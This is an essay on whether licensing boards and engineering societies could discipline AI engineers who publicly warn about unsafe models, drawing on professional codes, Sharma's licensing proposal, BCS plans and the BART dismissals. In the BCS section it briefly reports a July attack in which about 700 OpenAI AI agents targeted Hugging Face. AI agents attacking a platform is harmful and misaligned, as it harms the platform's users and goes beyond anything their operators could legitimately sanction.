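# Can professional bodies for AI engineers restrict their members' public dissent about safety?

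## Who can stop an AI engineer from speaking in public

A professional body is an organisation that sets standards for an occupation and can admit, discipline or exclude the people who practise it. In most countries doctors and lawyers answer to such a body by law. Engineers answer to one for some kinds of work, but people who write software or train AI models usually don't have to. As AI systems have grown more capable, computing societies and others have proposed that AI engineers should need a licence. A body that grants licences can also revoke them. If a member warned the public about a dangerous system, the body could use that power to defend her against her employer or to end her career.

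Suppose an engineer runs safety tests at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The company plans to release a new model in three weeks. In one of her tests, the model gave usable answers to dangerous requests more often than the company's limit allows. She thinks the model failed, but her manager thinks the test was badly designed and wants to release the model anyway. She may be mistaken, but she has the results and wants to tell the public before it is released.

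### Four parties with a hold on her

An AI engineer's employer has the most direct power to stop her from speaking. It can dismiss her and, if she signed a confidentiality agreement, sue her. Some employers have also used non-disparagement clauses, which are contract terms that forbid a person to criticise the company, sometimes after leaving it. Retaliation is any harm an employer inflicts on someone for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. The law forbids it only in some circumstances.

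If an AI engineer belongs to a professional society, its officers can reprimand or expel her. If her occupation required a licence, a licensing board could withdraw it, and she could no longer work in the field at any company.

The state can stop an AI engineer from speaking in public only if her work involves secret material, such as a model built for a defence ministry. Secrecy law can then make disclosure a crime, and ordinary whistleblower protection may not apply. The Engineering Council, which keeps the United Kingdom's register of engineers, warns in its guidance *Whistleblowing* that the British whistleblower statute may, in exceptional circumstances, not cover people in the armed forces or national security work. They must then raise concerns only through the chain of command.

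### What a member loses on exclusion

A voluntary society, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), is a professional body whose members can leave or be expelled without losing their right to practise. Under the ACM enforcement procedures in force in August 2022, an individual may file a complaint against a member. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include suspension, a ban from conferences and a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications. A member who contests the outcome can have a hearing before the ACM's Council, where a sanction requires the votes of three-fourths of all Council members. A publishing ban might hurt a researcher more than expulsion, but she would keep her job and could take another. The ACM also expects everyone involved in a case to keep it confidential and may treat a breach as a further violation, so a member facing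 discipline for speaking out could not freely discuss the case.

A licensing board has legal power to decide who may practise an occupation or use its title, so a member it excludes loses the work, or at least the title. A compulsory association is a professional body that practitioners must by law join and usually pay for. A member excluded from one also loses the right to practise, and a dissenter who stays keeps paying dues to an organisation that may argue against her in public.

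Courts can limit all of these bodies, but not equally. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price. A federal court ordered it to rescind the rule under antitrust law, in litigation that reached the Supreme Court in 1978. According to the society's executive committee, the judgment did not affect state registration boards, which kept their own bans on competitive bidding. The dispute concerned fees, not safety warnings, but in this case a voluntary society had to drop a rule it could discipline members for breaking, while boards with state power could keep similar rules.

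None of these bodies can currently stop the engineer from building AI models in the United Kingdom. The Engineering Council describes British engineering as self-regulated, with no general restriction on the right to practise. Statute, regulations or industry standards reserve some work, mostly safety-related, for licensed or approved people. The law also protects titles such as Chartered Engineer, which only people on the Council's register may use, but registration is "not mandatory", according to the Council's *Recognition in the UK*. An AI engineer removed from the register would lose the right to use such a title. In *Delivering on the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published by BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, its president Alastair Revell asks the government to make Chartered status a licence to practise in fields like AI, so that removal would mean being "struck off".

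The American position is harder to document because each state licenses engineers under its own law. The NSPE tells members to conform with state registration laws, but no state is known to require a licence for designing, training or releasing an AI model. The absence of a known rule is weaker evidence than the Engineering Council's direct statement, but it supports the same conclusion. In both countries, then, it is the employer who can take away the engineer's livelihood now, and the state can punish her if the material she discloses is secret.

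### Three places to take a concern

The engineer could object internally by telling her manager, a safety team or the company's directors that the model failed. She could report the failure to a regulator or another outside authority with power to act. Or she could dissent publicly by making a statement to the press or the public that contradicts or criticises her employer or profession on safety. Whistleblower laws protect a disclosure only if its content and recipient meet set conditions, which are usually hardest to meet when the recipient is a newspaper.

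The Engineering Council uses "whistleblowing" for concerns raised "either within the workplace or externally", and its policy statement requires registered engineers to raise a whistleblowing issue "only when all other routes have been exhausted". Read literally, that would make even a formal complaint inside the company a last resort. The Council is less strict in its more detailed guidance. It recommends internal reporting as usually the safest and most effective route, but adds that the law does not require an engineer to report internally first and that she may sometimes need to contact an outside body immediately. It names regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Civil Aviation Authority. It also advises her to seek expert opinion on whether her concern is legitimate.

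The Council's guidance has one sentence on public dissent, which says it is "not advisable to use social media or other public facing routes". This is advice, with no penalty attached for ignoring it. The requirement to exhaust other routes has more force, since the Council warns that engineers who fail in their professional obligations may face their institution's disciplinary procedures and removal from the register. An engineer who posted her test results online before speaking to anyone would struggle to defend herself under that requirement. Staying silent is also risky, because the Council describes an ethical responsibility to act on a material and unmanaged danger, and possible legal liability for an engineer who fails to take action that was part of her own professional duty.

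British whistleblower law would only partly help an AI engineer, because a professional institution's disciplinary panel is not her employer. According to the Council, the Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers from detrimental treatment by their employer and voids gagging clauses that would silence a whistleblower.

### The duty to report danger

The computing and engineering societies all ask members to put the public first, but they differ on what a member must then do. The ACM (2018) goes furthest on AI. Its members must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm, and if leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The ACM asks for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or else not deploy it. Members must tell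 "appropriate parties", which the ACM does not define, about any issue that might result in major risk. The ACM also cautions that capricious or misguided reporting can do harm, so an engineer would have to check her findings carefully before raising the alarm.

Members of the IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, promise "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The promise doesn't specify a recipient, so on its face it would cover a public blog post as well as an internal memo. This makes it the wording most favourable to public dissent among these codes.

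Under the NSPE's narrower rule, an engineer must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" when someone overrules her judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. The BCS asks its members to have "due regard" for public health, privacy, security and wellbeing. Under its explanatory notes (BCS, 2022), a member should point out the likely risks and consequences if her employer's instructions conflict with her professional judgement, but the notes impose no express duty to raise the matter outside the organisation.

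The ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, as it stood in 2014, states that engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, and should disclose actual or potential dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities". Under that rule, the engineer in the example could refuse to sign off on the release. The code does not make clear whether a journalist is an appropriate person.

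### Confidentiality and courtesy

Most of what the engineer knows is her employer's confidential information, and here the societies are stricter. The ACM makes an exception for information that is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own regulations or the ACM code. That might well cover a test result over the company's own limit, but the member should disclose it only to appropriate authorities, which would include a regulator but not the press. A separate principle gives her a little more room. Members must follow their organisation's rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking them. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels first, and must accept responsibility for the consequences if they break it. An engineer who went public could cite that principle, but the code's wording on confidentiality is plainer and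 counts against her.

The BCS allows members to disclose confidential information only with the permission of the employer or client, "or as required by legislation". Whistleblower statutes usually permit disclosure and protect the person who makes it, but don't require it. On a literal reading, a member could make a disclosure that the law protects and still break the BCS rule. A sensible disciplinary panel would probably not find a breach, because the BCS also tells members to support colleagues who blow the whistle in good faith and asks managers to see that nobody suffers for raising concerns, but the engineer would be relying on the panel's judgment. One NSPE rule forbids members to reveal information without consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. Another, on business affairs and technical processes, has no such exception.

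Public dissent can also involve criticising colleagues, since saying that a model failed implies that the manager who approved it made a serious mistake. None of the four societies bans honest criticism, and the BCS and the ACM both encourage it. The limits concern how a member criticises. NSPE members must not "maliciously or falsely" injure another engineer's reputation or employment, and if they believe that others are guilty of unethical or illegal practice, they must take the information to the proper authority. They may, however, publicly express technical opinions based on knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject. IEEE members also promise not to injure others falsely or maliciously, and not to retaliate against people who report violations of the code.

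The BCS wording gives a hostile complainant more grounds for a complaint. Its members must avoid injuring others by "false or malicious or negligent" action, so an honest warning based on a careless reading of a test could be a breach. They must also take no action that could bring the profession into disrepute, and truth is not a stated defence. An accurate warning that an AI company is about to release a dangerous model could still make the profession look bad. Members who learn of a breach must notify the society immediately, so colleagues in the BCS could be obliged both to support the engineer as a whistleblower and, if they thought she had broken confidence, to report her. Sanctions go up to expulsion.

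### When the duties collide

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has for decades published reasoned opinions on such conflicts, using real or hypothetical cases, as guidance to engineers. The cases concern buildings, bridges and factories rather than AI, but the Board has had to weigh the same two duties.

NSPE's Board has at times clearly put safety first. NSPE's *Confidentiality* (2014) recounts a 1976 case in which an engineer found that a factory's waste would lower the quality of a body of water below legal standards. The company paid him, ended his contract and told him not to write a report, then presented contrary data at a public hearing. The Board held that he had a duty to give his findings to the pollution authority. In 1989 it found that an engineer had acted unethically by keeping quiet about electrical and mechanical defects in an occupied apartment building, although his agreement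 with the owner made his report confidential.

Later opinions added conditions. NSPE's *Public Health and Safety* recounts a 1997 case in which an engineer inspecting a bridge for pavement damage noticed what looked like an old defect in a wall, near where a police officer had driven through it and died. His client asked him to leave the observation out of the final report. The Board approved of leaving it out because he was guessing from a visual inspection and nothing indicated that he had expertise in structures. But the Board said he had to follow up and make sure the public agency acted, and that going to another authority before then would have been an overreaction.

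In the 2014 opinion, the NSPE board considered an engineer who had investigated a structural failure under a confidentiality agreement. The parties to a lawsuit settled and permanently sealed his work, although he believed it could help prevent other failures. The board declined to follow its 1976 decision because it saw no immediate or imminent danger and called his belief "prospective and speculative". It suggested that he write a technical article that left out identifying facts. It said he should notify the authorities only if the client refused and he was convinced of an imminent or urgent threat.

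The AI engineer would have strong evidence, because measured results from a test she is competent to run are worth much more than a glance at a wall. She would have a harder time showing that the danger is imminent. The release is three weeks away, but any injury depends on what users later do with the model, and her employer could call that prospective and speculative too. She could answer that a company cannot easily undo the effects of a release, so a warning is only useful before any harm is visible. The Board's opinions contain no test for dangers of that kind. Its compromise would not help her much either, because the public can do little with a warning about an unnamed model from an unnamed company.

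The NSPE board came closest to the AI engineer's situation in a 2018 case. A quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer found that cheaper valves and switches from a new supplier could be unsafe, and he rejected the first shipment. His supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him, then fired him for insubordination when he went to senior management. The engineer then reported the danger to a federal agency. The board found the report justified and the firing unethical, stressing that he had first made a good-faith effort to exhaust the company's internal channels. The opinion was guidance and did not give him his job back. Because he had gone to an agency, the board did not have to decide whether he could have gone to a newspaper.

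## Proposals to license AI engineers

Engineers can cite a code of ethics when a manager overrules them, but their company doesn't have to follow it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to give professional standards legal force by licensing AI engineers, as doctors are licensed. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Washington University Law Review, 2025), she blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to.

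One of Sharma's examples is the rush to use AI against COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and some went from design to hospital use in four weeks. She cites reviewers who examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest images and found none fit for clinical use. She classes poor data and weak methods as technical errors, and selling a half-finished product to desperate hospitals as an ethical one. She thinks engineers would have been more careful if they could lose their livelihood for either kind of error.

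Sharma doesn't think legislation and lawsuits alone can solve the problem. Legislators move more slowly than the technology, and the government can't match AI companies' salaries. People who sue over a harmful system often struggle to prove what went wrong inside it.

### How the licence would work

American states usually license occupations, but Sharma wants the federal government to create a single licensing board because AI products cross state lines. Federal agencies already license pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Her board would include members of the public as well as engineers, and would decide who is competent to practise. She also wants AI degrees to include courses outside the technical core, since few now require any in safety, security or ethics.

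The board and the professional associations would then write mandatory technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, tested drafts in the field and opened them to public comment. She finds the existing standards for AI, including the ACM's code, "threadbare" by comparison.

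An engineer who broke the standards could be sued for malpractice. Courts would judge her by what competent engineers customarily do, relying on evidence from other engineers. People harmed by her work could sue even if they had no contract with her. Courts have refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers, partly because programmers have no licensing law or binding code of ethics.

A licensed engineer could also face a disciplinary tribunal, which would hear complaints from colleagues or the public. Sharma takes the penalties from medicine, where they range from censure, fines and retraining to suspension or loss of the licence. Complainants would not have to show that they had suffered a concrete injury, as the constitutional rule requires of people who sue. Sharma sees this as an advantage because AI often does small harms to many people. Dropping the requirement would also make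 it easier to file a complaint against an engineer who had spoken out.

Sharma would place most responsibility on whoever gives a product final approval. She cites as precedent the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers found that the engineer who sealed the final design was responsible for all of it, including parts handled by others. In an AI company, the person who signed off a model would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests. This would help the engineer with the failed test, at least inside the company, because if her manager needed a licence to approve the release, he would risk losing it by ignoring her results.

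### Who would need a licence

Sharma would require a licence only for commercial work. She would exempt academic research and contributions to open-source software. She compares researchers who explore the technology in labs to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory and are not practising medicine, since neither group is building something for public use.

This line is hard to draw inside a frontier developer. An engineer who trains a model for sale would need a licence under any reading. A colleague who studies how the model works, or invents a training method that the company may use next year, looks more like one of the exempt researchers. Sharma writes that research labs "merged with product factories overnight" once companies began competing with ChatGPT, and cites a count of 32 significant machine learning systems that industry produced in 2022, compared with three from universities.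 Much of the research that matters most for safety therefore happens inside companies that sell the results. A broad reading of her exemption would exempt many of their staff from licensing, and a company that wanted fewer licensed employees could classify more of them as researchers.

Sharma also leaves the licensing board to decide which tasks count as AI engineering, and lists compiling training data and testing models as open questions. The engineer in the example tests models, so she might not need a licence. Without one, she would not risk the board ending her career, but she would also have no licence to invoke when her manager overruled her. Testers are among the people most likely to find something worth a public warning, so a board that excluded them would leave many potential dissenters without professional backing.

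### Refusing an unsafe order

Sharma expects a licence to help engineers who hold one resist their employers' orders. An engineer told to breach a professional standard could refuse because complying would risk a lawsuit and her livelihood, and the order would expose her employer to liability too. Sharma argues that a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean substandard care. Similarly, if the profession decided that releasing the most capable models as open source was against the public interest and banned it, Meta could not force its engineers to do it.

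Sharma adds two practical reasons why employers might give way. They would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and would want to avoid claims. An engineer could take her licence to another company or use it to reassure investors in a company of her own. In an earlier version of the argument, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma writes that a licensed engineer would have "the trump card on development decisions".

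That is too strong where the engineers disagree. In the example, both sides could accept a rule against releasing a model that fails its safety tests, because their dispute is about whether the test was any good. Sharma's standard of customary care deliberately allows for more than one respectable opinion, so the manager might also meet it. The engineer could refuse to approve the release, and the company could ask another licensed engineer, who sincerely agreed with the manager, to approve it.

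Sharma also proposes no remedy for an engineer whose employer fires her for refusing, relying instead on the company's fear of liability to prevent such firings. Professional support is worth little without a legal remedy. The NSPE's board could call the firing in its boiler case unethical, but it could not restore the engineer's job.

Even a secure right to refuse would not give the engineer a right to speak publicly. Refusing means withholding her own work, while going to a newspaper means disclosing her employer's information and trying to change what other people do. Similarly, a surgeon may decline to perform an operation without gaining any right to publish the hospital's records. If the engineer refused to sign, a colleague could sign instead, and the release could go ahead without the public knowing about the dispute.

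### Sharing information outside the company

Sharma argues from aviation and medicine that the law should require AI companies to share information about serious risks and promising precautions. AI developers are reluctant to share reports of harmful incidents, and she says airlines once were too. Aviation associations now encourage airlines, manufacturers and individual professionals to report safety problems, so that the industry can issue bulletins and change its procedures. She also cites the American Medical Association, which condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain. Legislators later stopped holders of patents on surgical procedures from enforcing them against other medical professionals.

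The recipients Sharma has in mind are mostly other professionals. She mentions warnings to the public once, when she writes that individual engineers, industry bodies and regulators with a fuller picture of incidents would be "better positioned to warn the public of risks". She does not say what a licensed engineer could tell the public without being disciplined. Her article contains no rule on members' public dissent, no protection for members who contradict their employers in the press, and no limit on the board's power to punish them for it.

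The surgical patents also show the limits of a profession's own declarations. The AMA could condemn secrecy, but stopping patent holders from asserting their rights took legislation. Similarly, if an AI engineer's professional code required her to disclose a danger and her confidentiality agreement prohibited it, she would need a statute or a court to make the code prevail.

### Punishing false statements

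Sharma's silence on dissent matters more because she approves of boards that discipline members for false claims. In the 2025 article, she says the legal profession promoted moral behaviour when it "punished its own for denying a legitimate election". In the 2023 version, she cites doctors who lost their licences for spreading misinformation about the COVID-19 vaccine, though she notes that this met with resistance. She also cites the Washington, D.C., ethics board that recommended disbarring Rudy Giuliani for supporting Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election.

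A board that judges claims about vaccines or an election can compare them with a large body of evidence. A warning about an unreleased AI model is usually a forecast from a few tests, and the best evidence may belong to the company developing it. If a licensing board could punish misinformation about AI, it would have to decide whether an engineer's tests were sound before anyone knew what the model would do in use. Some of the practising engineers on the board might work for her employer or its competitors. She could lose her licence for a correct warning because most of her profession disagreed with her at the time.

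Sharma writes that an engineer does not commit malpractice by holding a minority opinion if it is a valid school of thought with the support of responsible authority. She applies this to engineering decisions that end up in court, but a licensing statute could extend it to public statements, so that a member who warned of a danger in good faith, with some expert support, would be safe from discipline. It would still not protect the first person to notice a new danger, since no school of thought would exist yet. To cover that person, the statute would have to base protection on whether they were honest and had checked their results, regardless of how many experts agreed.

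Sharma's proposal leaves engineers to depend on other law, which might protect some of their public dissent. American courts limit how licensing boards can punish members for speaking, but medical regulators in other countries have disciplined doctors for public criticism.

### Protecting the public from the profession

Sharma discusses at length the danger of professional protectionism, in which members use their licensing system for their own benefit. She describes three forms it can take.

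Professionals might lower the standard that courts hold them to. Sharma says that American doctors, under pressure from lawsuits and insurers, invited state legislatures to take control of medical standards. The legislatures wrote practice guidelines into statutes that soon became outdated, and capped the damages that injured patients could recover. She wants the federal government to refuse to write AI standards into statute and to stop insurers from pressing engineers to compromise those standards.

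Boards may also fail to enforce their standards. State medical boards are short of staff and money, and the public often sees their discipline as slow, secret and lenient. Sharma proposes a well-funded board with a transparent disciplinary process and lay members who have an interest in enforcement. She would also allow a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accountants.

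Finally, members may keep competitors out. Doctors who control licensing boards have limited entry to medicine and required a doctor's involvement where patients don't need one. Sharma would give non-practising engineers as many seats on the board as practising ones, and would rely on antitrust law to restrain it. She cites the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims unless the state clearly authorises and actively supervises what they do. Her proposed board would be federal, so that ruling would not automatically apply to it.

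Some of these safeguards would help a dissenter. An open hearing would make it harder for colleagues to punish her on a pretext, and lay members might care more about the danger than about the profession's image. But antitrust law protects competition, so it would do little for a member disciplined for criticism. Better enforcement could even hurt her, because a well-funded AI board with a vague rule on misleading statements would have the means to pursue the borderline cases that understaffed medical boards rarely take up.

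### The BCS proposals

In *Living with AI and emerging technologies* (2024), Britain's BCS called for everyone in a high-stakes AI role to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. It argues that a register would make an AI version of the Post Office Horizon scandal less likely. In that scandal, people without IT expertise used computer-generated evidence to prosecute sub-postmasters, who ran local branches.

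The BCS proposal covers people according to the stakes of their job, while Sharma's depends on whether the work is commercial. A safety tester at a frontier developer would probably fall within the BCS definition even if her employer called her a researcher. The BCS also wants chief executives and boards without technical training to share accountability, and would require organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of AI. According to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*, the BCS's later plans would in practice require senior technology leaders to become chartered, much as accountants do. A manager who overruled an engineer could then face discipline as well.

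Unlike Sharma, the BCS explicitly recommends whistleblowing routes. Graham Turner reports in *BCS Warns Against 'AI Version' of Post Office Scandal* that the BCS wants AI professionals to have "clear and visible routes" if someone asks them to act unethically or to deploy AI in a way that harms colleagues, customers or society. Its chief executive at the time, Rashik Parmar, spoke of channels "within organisations". Such channels would help the engineer take her results past her manager, but would not protect her if she took them to a newspaper.

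Compulsory registration would also make the BCS's existing rule against bringing the profession into disrepute more dangerous for dissenters. An engineer who needed registration to do her job could lose her career over an accurate but embarrassing warning. Dissenters could not safely welcome the BCS's proposal unless the BCS first rewrote the rule or exempted safety warnings from it.

The BCS supported its 2024 recommendations with a 2023 survey of IT professionals (1,304 of them, according to Tech Monitor). The BCS reports in *PM should make ethics a priority at AI safety summit* that 81% thought it vital for technologists to be able to show their ethical credentials through recognised professional standards. These respondents did not necessarily support a compulsory licence, since a voluntary certificate would also let technologists show their credentials in this way.

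The survey's best-known result is that 19% of respondents, or about 250 people, had faced an ethical challenge in the past year. The BCS describes these as challenges in their work generally, while Tech Monitor says they arose during the deployment of a high-stakes technology system, which would make the figure more striking. The respondents were IT professionals in general, and staff at frontier developers may have quite different experiences. Tech Monitor also reports that many respondents felt their organisations did not support them when they raised ethical problems. This is some evidence that internal routes for raising concerns need improvement, but the 19% figure doesn't measure how many people spoke publicly or suffered for it.

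The public appears to favour compulsory registration. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of over 2,000 British adults for a later BCS report, and 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a public register (Engineering Council, *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report*, 2025). People who want a register of competent engineers may have no view on whether it should govern what those engineers say.

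The BCS renewed its call on 24 September 2026, when its deputy president, Emma Logan, spoke at a technology conference in Edinburgh. Kevin O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* that she cited the July attack in which roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Logan compared AI with medicine and aviation and called for standards, independent scrutiny and "regulation where it is needed". She said professionalism includes moments when "you're required to challenge something, even if doing so is awkward".

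A duty to challenge goes further than Sharma's right to refuse, because an engineer who declined to sign without challenging anyone would not have fulfilled it. In O'Sullivan's account, Logan did not specify whom the engineer should challenge or what should happen to an employer who retaliates. The engineer in the example has already fulfilled the duty if it ends with her manager, but a duty that extends to the public would conflict with the BCS's own rule on confidential information. A licensing law would have to settle that conflict, or engineers could be disciplined for speaking publicly as well as for staying silent.

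In 2023 Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues also proposed a statutory profession for AI, one based on legislation. Unlike a voluntary society's code, legislation could require both employers and disciplinary panels to respect a public warning. But it could also give legal force to a vague ban on unprofessional statements.

### The case against licensing

The argument over licensing is older than the current AI industry. The ACM refused to support licensing software engineers, although its code allows for whistleblowing. A computing society can therefore want its members to speak up without supporting a board that controls their right to work.

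Many objections concern whether AI engineering is ready to become a profession. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, has proposed treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but Sharma acknowledges that he doubts the same standard suits AI engineers. The field is new, and its members do not agree on standards. Sharma replies that this is a reason to organise the profession, since licensing would push engineers to develop standards. She adds that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that even an incomplete standard can prohibit the worst practices.

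Her reply is more convincing about competence than about dissent. A board can require basic statistics without settling every scientific dispute. But to decide whether a warning was reckless, it needs some idea of how dangerous the model is, which is what experts disagree about most. The less experts agree about AI risk, the more a disciplinary ruling on a public warning would depend on the panel members' own opinions.

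The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, has "mixed feelings" about Sharma's proposal. He sees its appeal, but licensing software engineers never seemed feasible to him, and he isn't sure it is now. He gives no detailed reasons, but several readers gave their own in the comments. One pointed out that anyone can download a model from another country, modify it and share it, so a board would struggle to control who builds AI. Another thought licensing worked best in slow-moving fields with settled practices. The commenters are anonymous or little known, but the enforcement problem is real. A national board would have the most power over engineers at large, visible companies in its own country, who are also the best placed to warn the public about the most capable models.

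A commenter who signed as Aaron came closest to addressing dissent. He warned that if there were no lawful reason to fire someone, a reason could be made up to take away their licence. He offered no example. Under Sharma's plan, a company could do something similar without making up a reason. A manager could complain to the tribunal that the engineer had misread her test or broken confidence. Even if she won, she would have spent months defending her livelihood, and her colleagues would have seen what happened to her after she warned the public.

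Critics of licensing also argue that it raises prices and keeps people out of work without improving quality. Sharma concedes that some licences are hard to justify. American cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she answers that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of a service, and that this is true of AI. Making licences harder to obtain may also discourage dissent, because engineers would have more to lose by saying something that could lead to a complaint.

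### Computing bodies that already have statutory power

Nigeria and Zambia already have statutory computing bodies, which are a closer comparison for AI engineers than the bodies that regulate doctors or lawyers. Sharma does not discuss either country. It is not yet established whether these bodies' conduct rules cover members' public statements, or whether either body has used such a rule against a member who raised a safety concern. Such cases would be direct evidence of how a computing regulator treats dissent, though most members would be ordinary IT staff with no connection to a frontier developer. An absence of cases would be harder to interpret, since members might be free to speak or might have learned to keep quiet.

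## Two engineering societies: the BART dismissals and the Hurricane Katrina inquiry

American engineering societies dealt with dissenting engineers decades before anyone proposed licensing AI engineers. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who had warned about its automatic train control. The IEEE later supported them in court. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reviewed the US Army Corps of Engineers' inquiry into why the levees had failed. The leader of an independent investigation later accused ASCE and the Corps of trying to silence his team.

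Both societies are voluntary, so neither could stop a member from working. Both disputes are well known because the people involved kept writing about them for years. A society that quietly helped a dissenter, or quietly talked one out of speaking, would leave much less evidence. The two cases therefore show what a society can do under pressure, but not how often societies support or fail their members.

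### The BART dismissals

BART's trains were designed to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. Westinghouse was building the control system as a subcontractor to a consortium of three large engineering firms. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, worried that no systems engineering group was overseeing the work on control and propulsion. Max Blankenzee, a programmer analyst, shared his concerns. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer who monitored installation and testing, thought some of the contractors' work was sloppy.

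All three told their managers. According to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, the managers told Hjortsvang and Blankenzee "don't make trouble" and ignored Bruder. Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University, led the IEEE committee that later took up their case, so he was not a neutral observer.

In November 1971 the engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Friedlander, in *Case three engineers vs BART*, reports that Hjortsvang described this as a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention and thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to publicise their proposals. Helix nevertheless raised the matter at a public board meeting in late February 1972, where a consulting engineer presented the criticisms and the consortium and Westinghouse replied. The directors backed management by ten votes to two, according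 to the Online Ethics Center's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, an extract from a book by Unger, though one of Unger's sources put the vote at eight to two.

BART's managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. On 3 March, or 2 March in Hjortsvang's account, they told the three men to resign or be fired. All three refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons. Hjortsvang said the general manager accused them of disloyalty. Unger writes that the men took one to two years to re-establish their careers, and that there are indications BART made it harder for them to find work.

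On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train sped up when it should have slowed down. It crashed at Fremont station, injuring a few people but killing no one. Unger treats the crash as decisive proof that the engineers were right, but one faulty component is weaker evidence than that, because they had complained about oversight and workmanship in general. Better support comes from a later study for the California State Senate, in which three distinguished engineers, including a past president of the IEEE, concluded that the engineering of the train control system was substandard.

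### What the societies did for the BART engineers

The California Society of Professional Engineers was the first society to help. Bruder, who held an engineering licence, phoned its president, William Jones, shortly before the board meeting. Two members of its local Diablo chapter, Roy Anderson and Gilbert Verdugo, checked the engineers' arguments and found them essentially correct. After the dismissals, Jones tried without success to change the minds of BART's managers. The society sent the State Senate a report on poor engineering at BART, but the staff study that followed left out what had happened to the three men.

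In November 1972, a month after the crash, some of the society's officers charged the Diablo chapter with unethical behaviour for investigating BART, citing a rule in the society's code against criticising other engineers. Jones was one of these officers, although he had asked for the investigation. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter for protecting the public. But the society then dropped out of the dispute. Unger writes that this was apparently because members who worked for the consortium put pressure on it. Anderson (1974), in *Ethical professionals without support*, asked whether engineering societies could protect members who followed their ethics, and concluded that the answer "probably is no". He had a grievance, since his chapter had faced the charge, but his pessimism is understandable. Although the rule led to no punishment, it let officers turn a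 safety dispute into a disciplinary one.

The IEEE became involved later. Its Committee on Social Implications of Technology published an article about the dismissals in September 1973, eighteen months after they happened. In March 1974 the committee asked the IEEE's board to intervene for the BART engineers and to set up a permanent way to support others like them. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers legal argument.

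The brief stated general principles and avoided siding directly with the engineers. American employers could usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, but the brief relied on an exception for dismissals that go against public policy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*. The IEEE's lawyers argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that forbids the employer from dismissing the engineer for a genuine effort to meet an ethical duty to protect the public.

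The engineers, who had sued for $885,000, settled soon afterwards for a reported $75,000. Unger writes that people credit the brief with bringing about the settlement. The timing fits, but BART may have had other reasons to settle. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument. Lawyers have used the same reasoning in later cases, so the brief may have helped other engineers more than these three.

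The IEEE filed its brief almost three years after BART dismissed the engineers and more than two years after the crash. The society helped them get some money, but it did not get their jobs back or prevent the accident. In 1978 the IEEE's social implications group gave the three men its first Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest (Unger, 2010). Support that came this late would not help an AI engineer who had three weeks before a model's release.

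### The rise and closure of the IEEE's ethics support

The IEEE did not act on the request for permanent support until 1978, when it created a Member Conduct Committee. The committee could discipline members who broke the code of ethics and recommend support for members whose employers punished them for following it. That year the IEEE supported Virginia Edgerton, whose employer had fired her for trying to stop a new police dispatch system from degrading New York City's 911 service (described in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*). After that, the committee's support work almost stopped for 18 years. Unger's *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999) attributes this to a lack of publicity, since most members did not know the committee could help them. The committee used its disciplinary power only once in the same period.

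In the 1990s the IEEE tried to help members earlier. Its board endorsed a programme of ethics support in November 1994 and formed an Ethics Committee the following year. In August 1996 the committee opened a hotline, staffed partly by volunteers, which received one or two enquiries a week, mostly by email. The volunteers did not give legal advice or claim to speak for the IEEE.

Some of the enquiries came from people in much the same position as an AI safety tester. A software engineer at a hospital reported that his group was behind schedule on software for monitoring intensive care patients and planned to catch up by cutting back on tests. Another engineer's managers had told him to falsify tests of computer chip wafers. The volunteers sometimes told callers that they had a good case but little chance of proving it, and would do better to look for another job. In two cases they suggested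 applying to the Member Conduct Committee, which recommended support. The IEEE's Executive Committee approved it, which had not happened since Edgerton's case.

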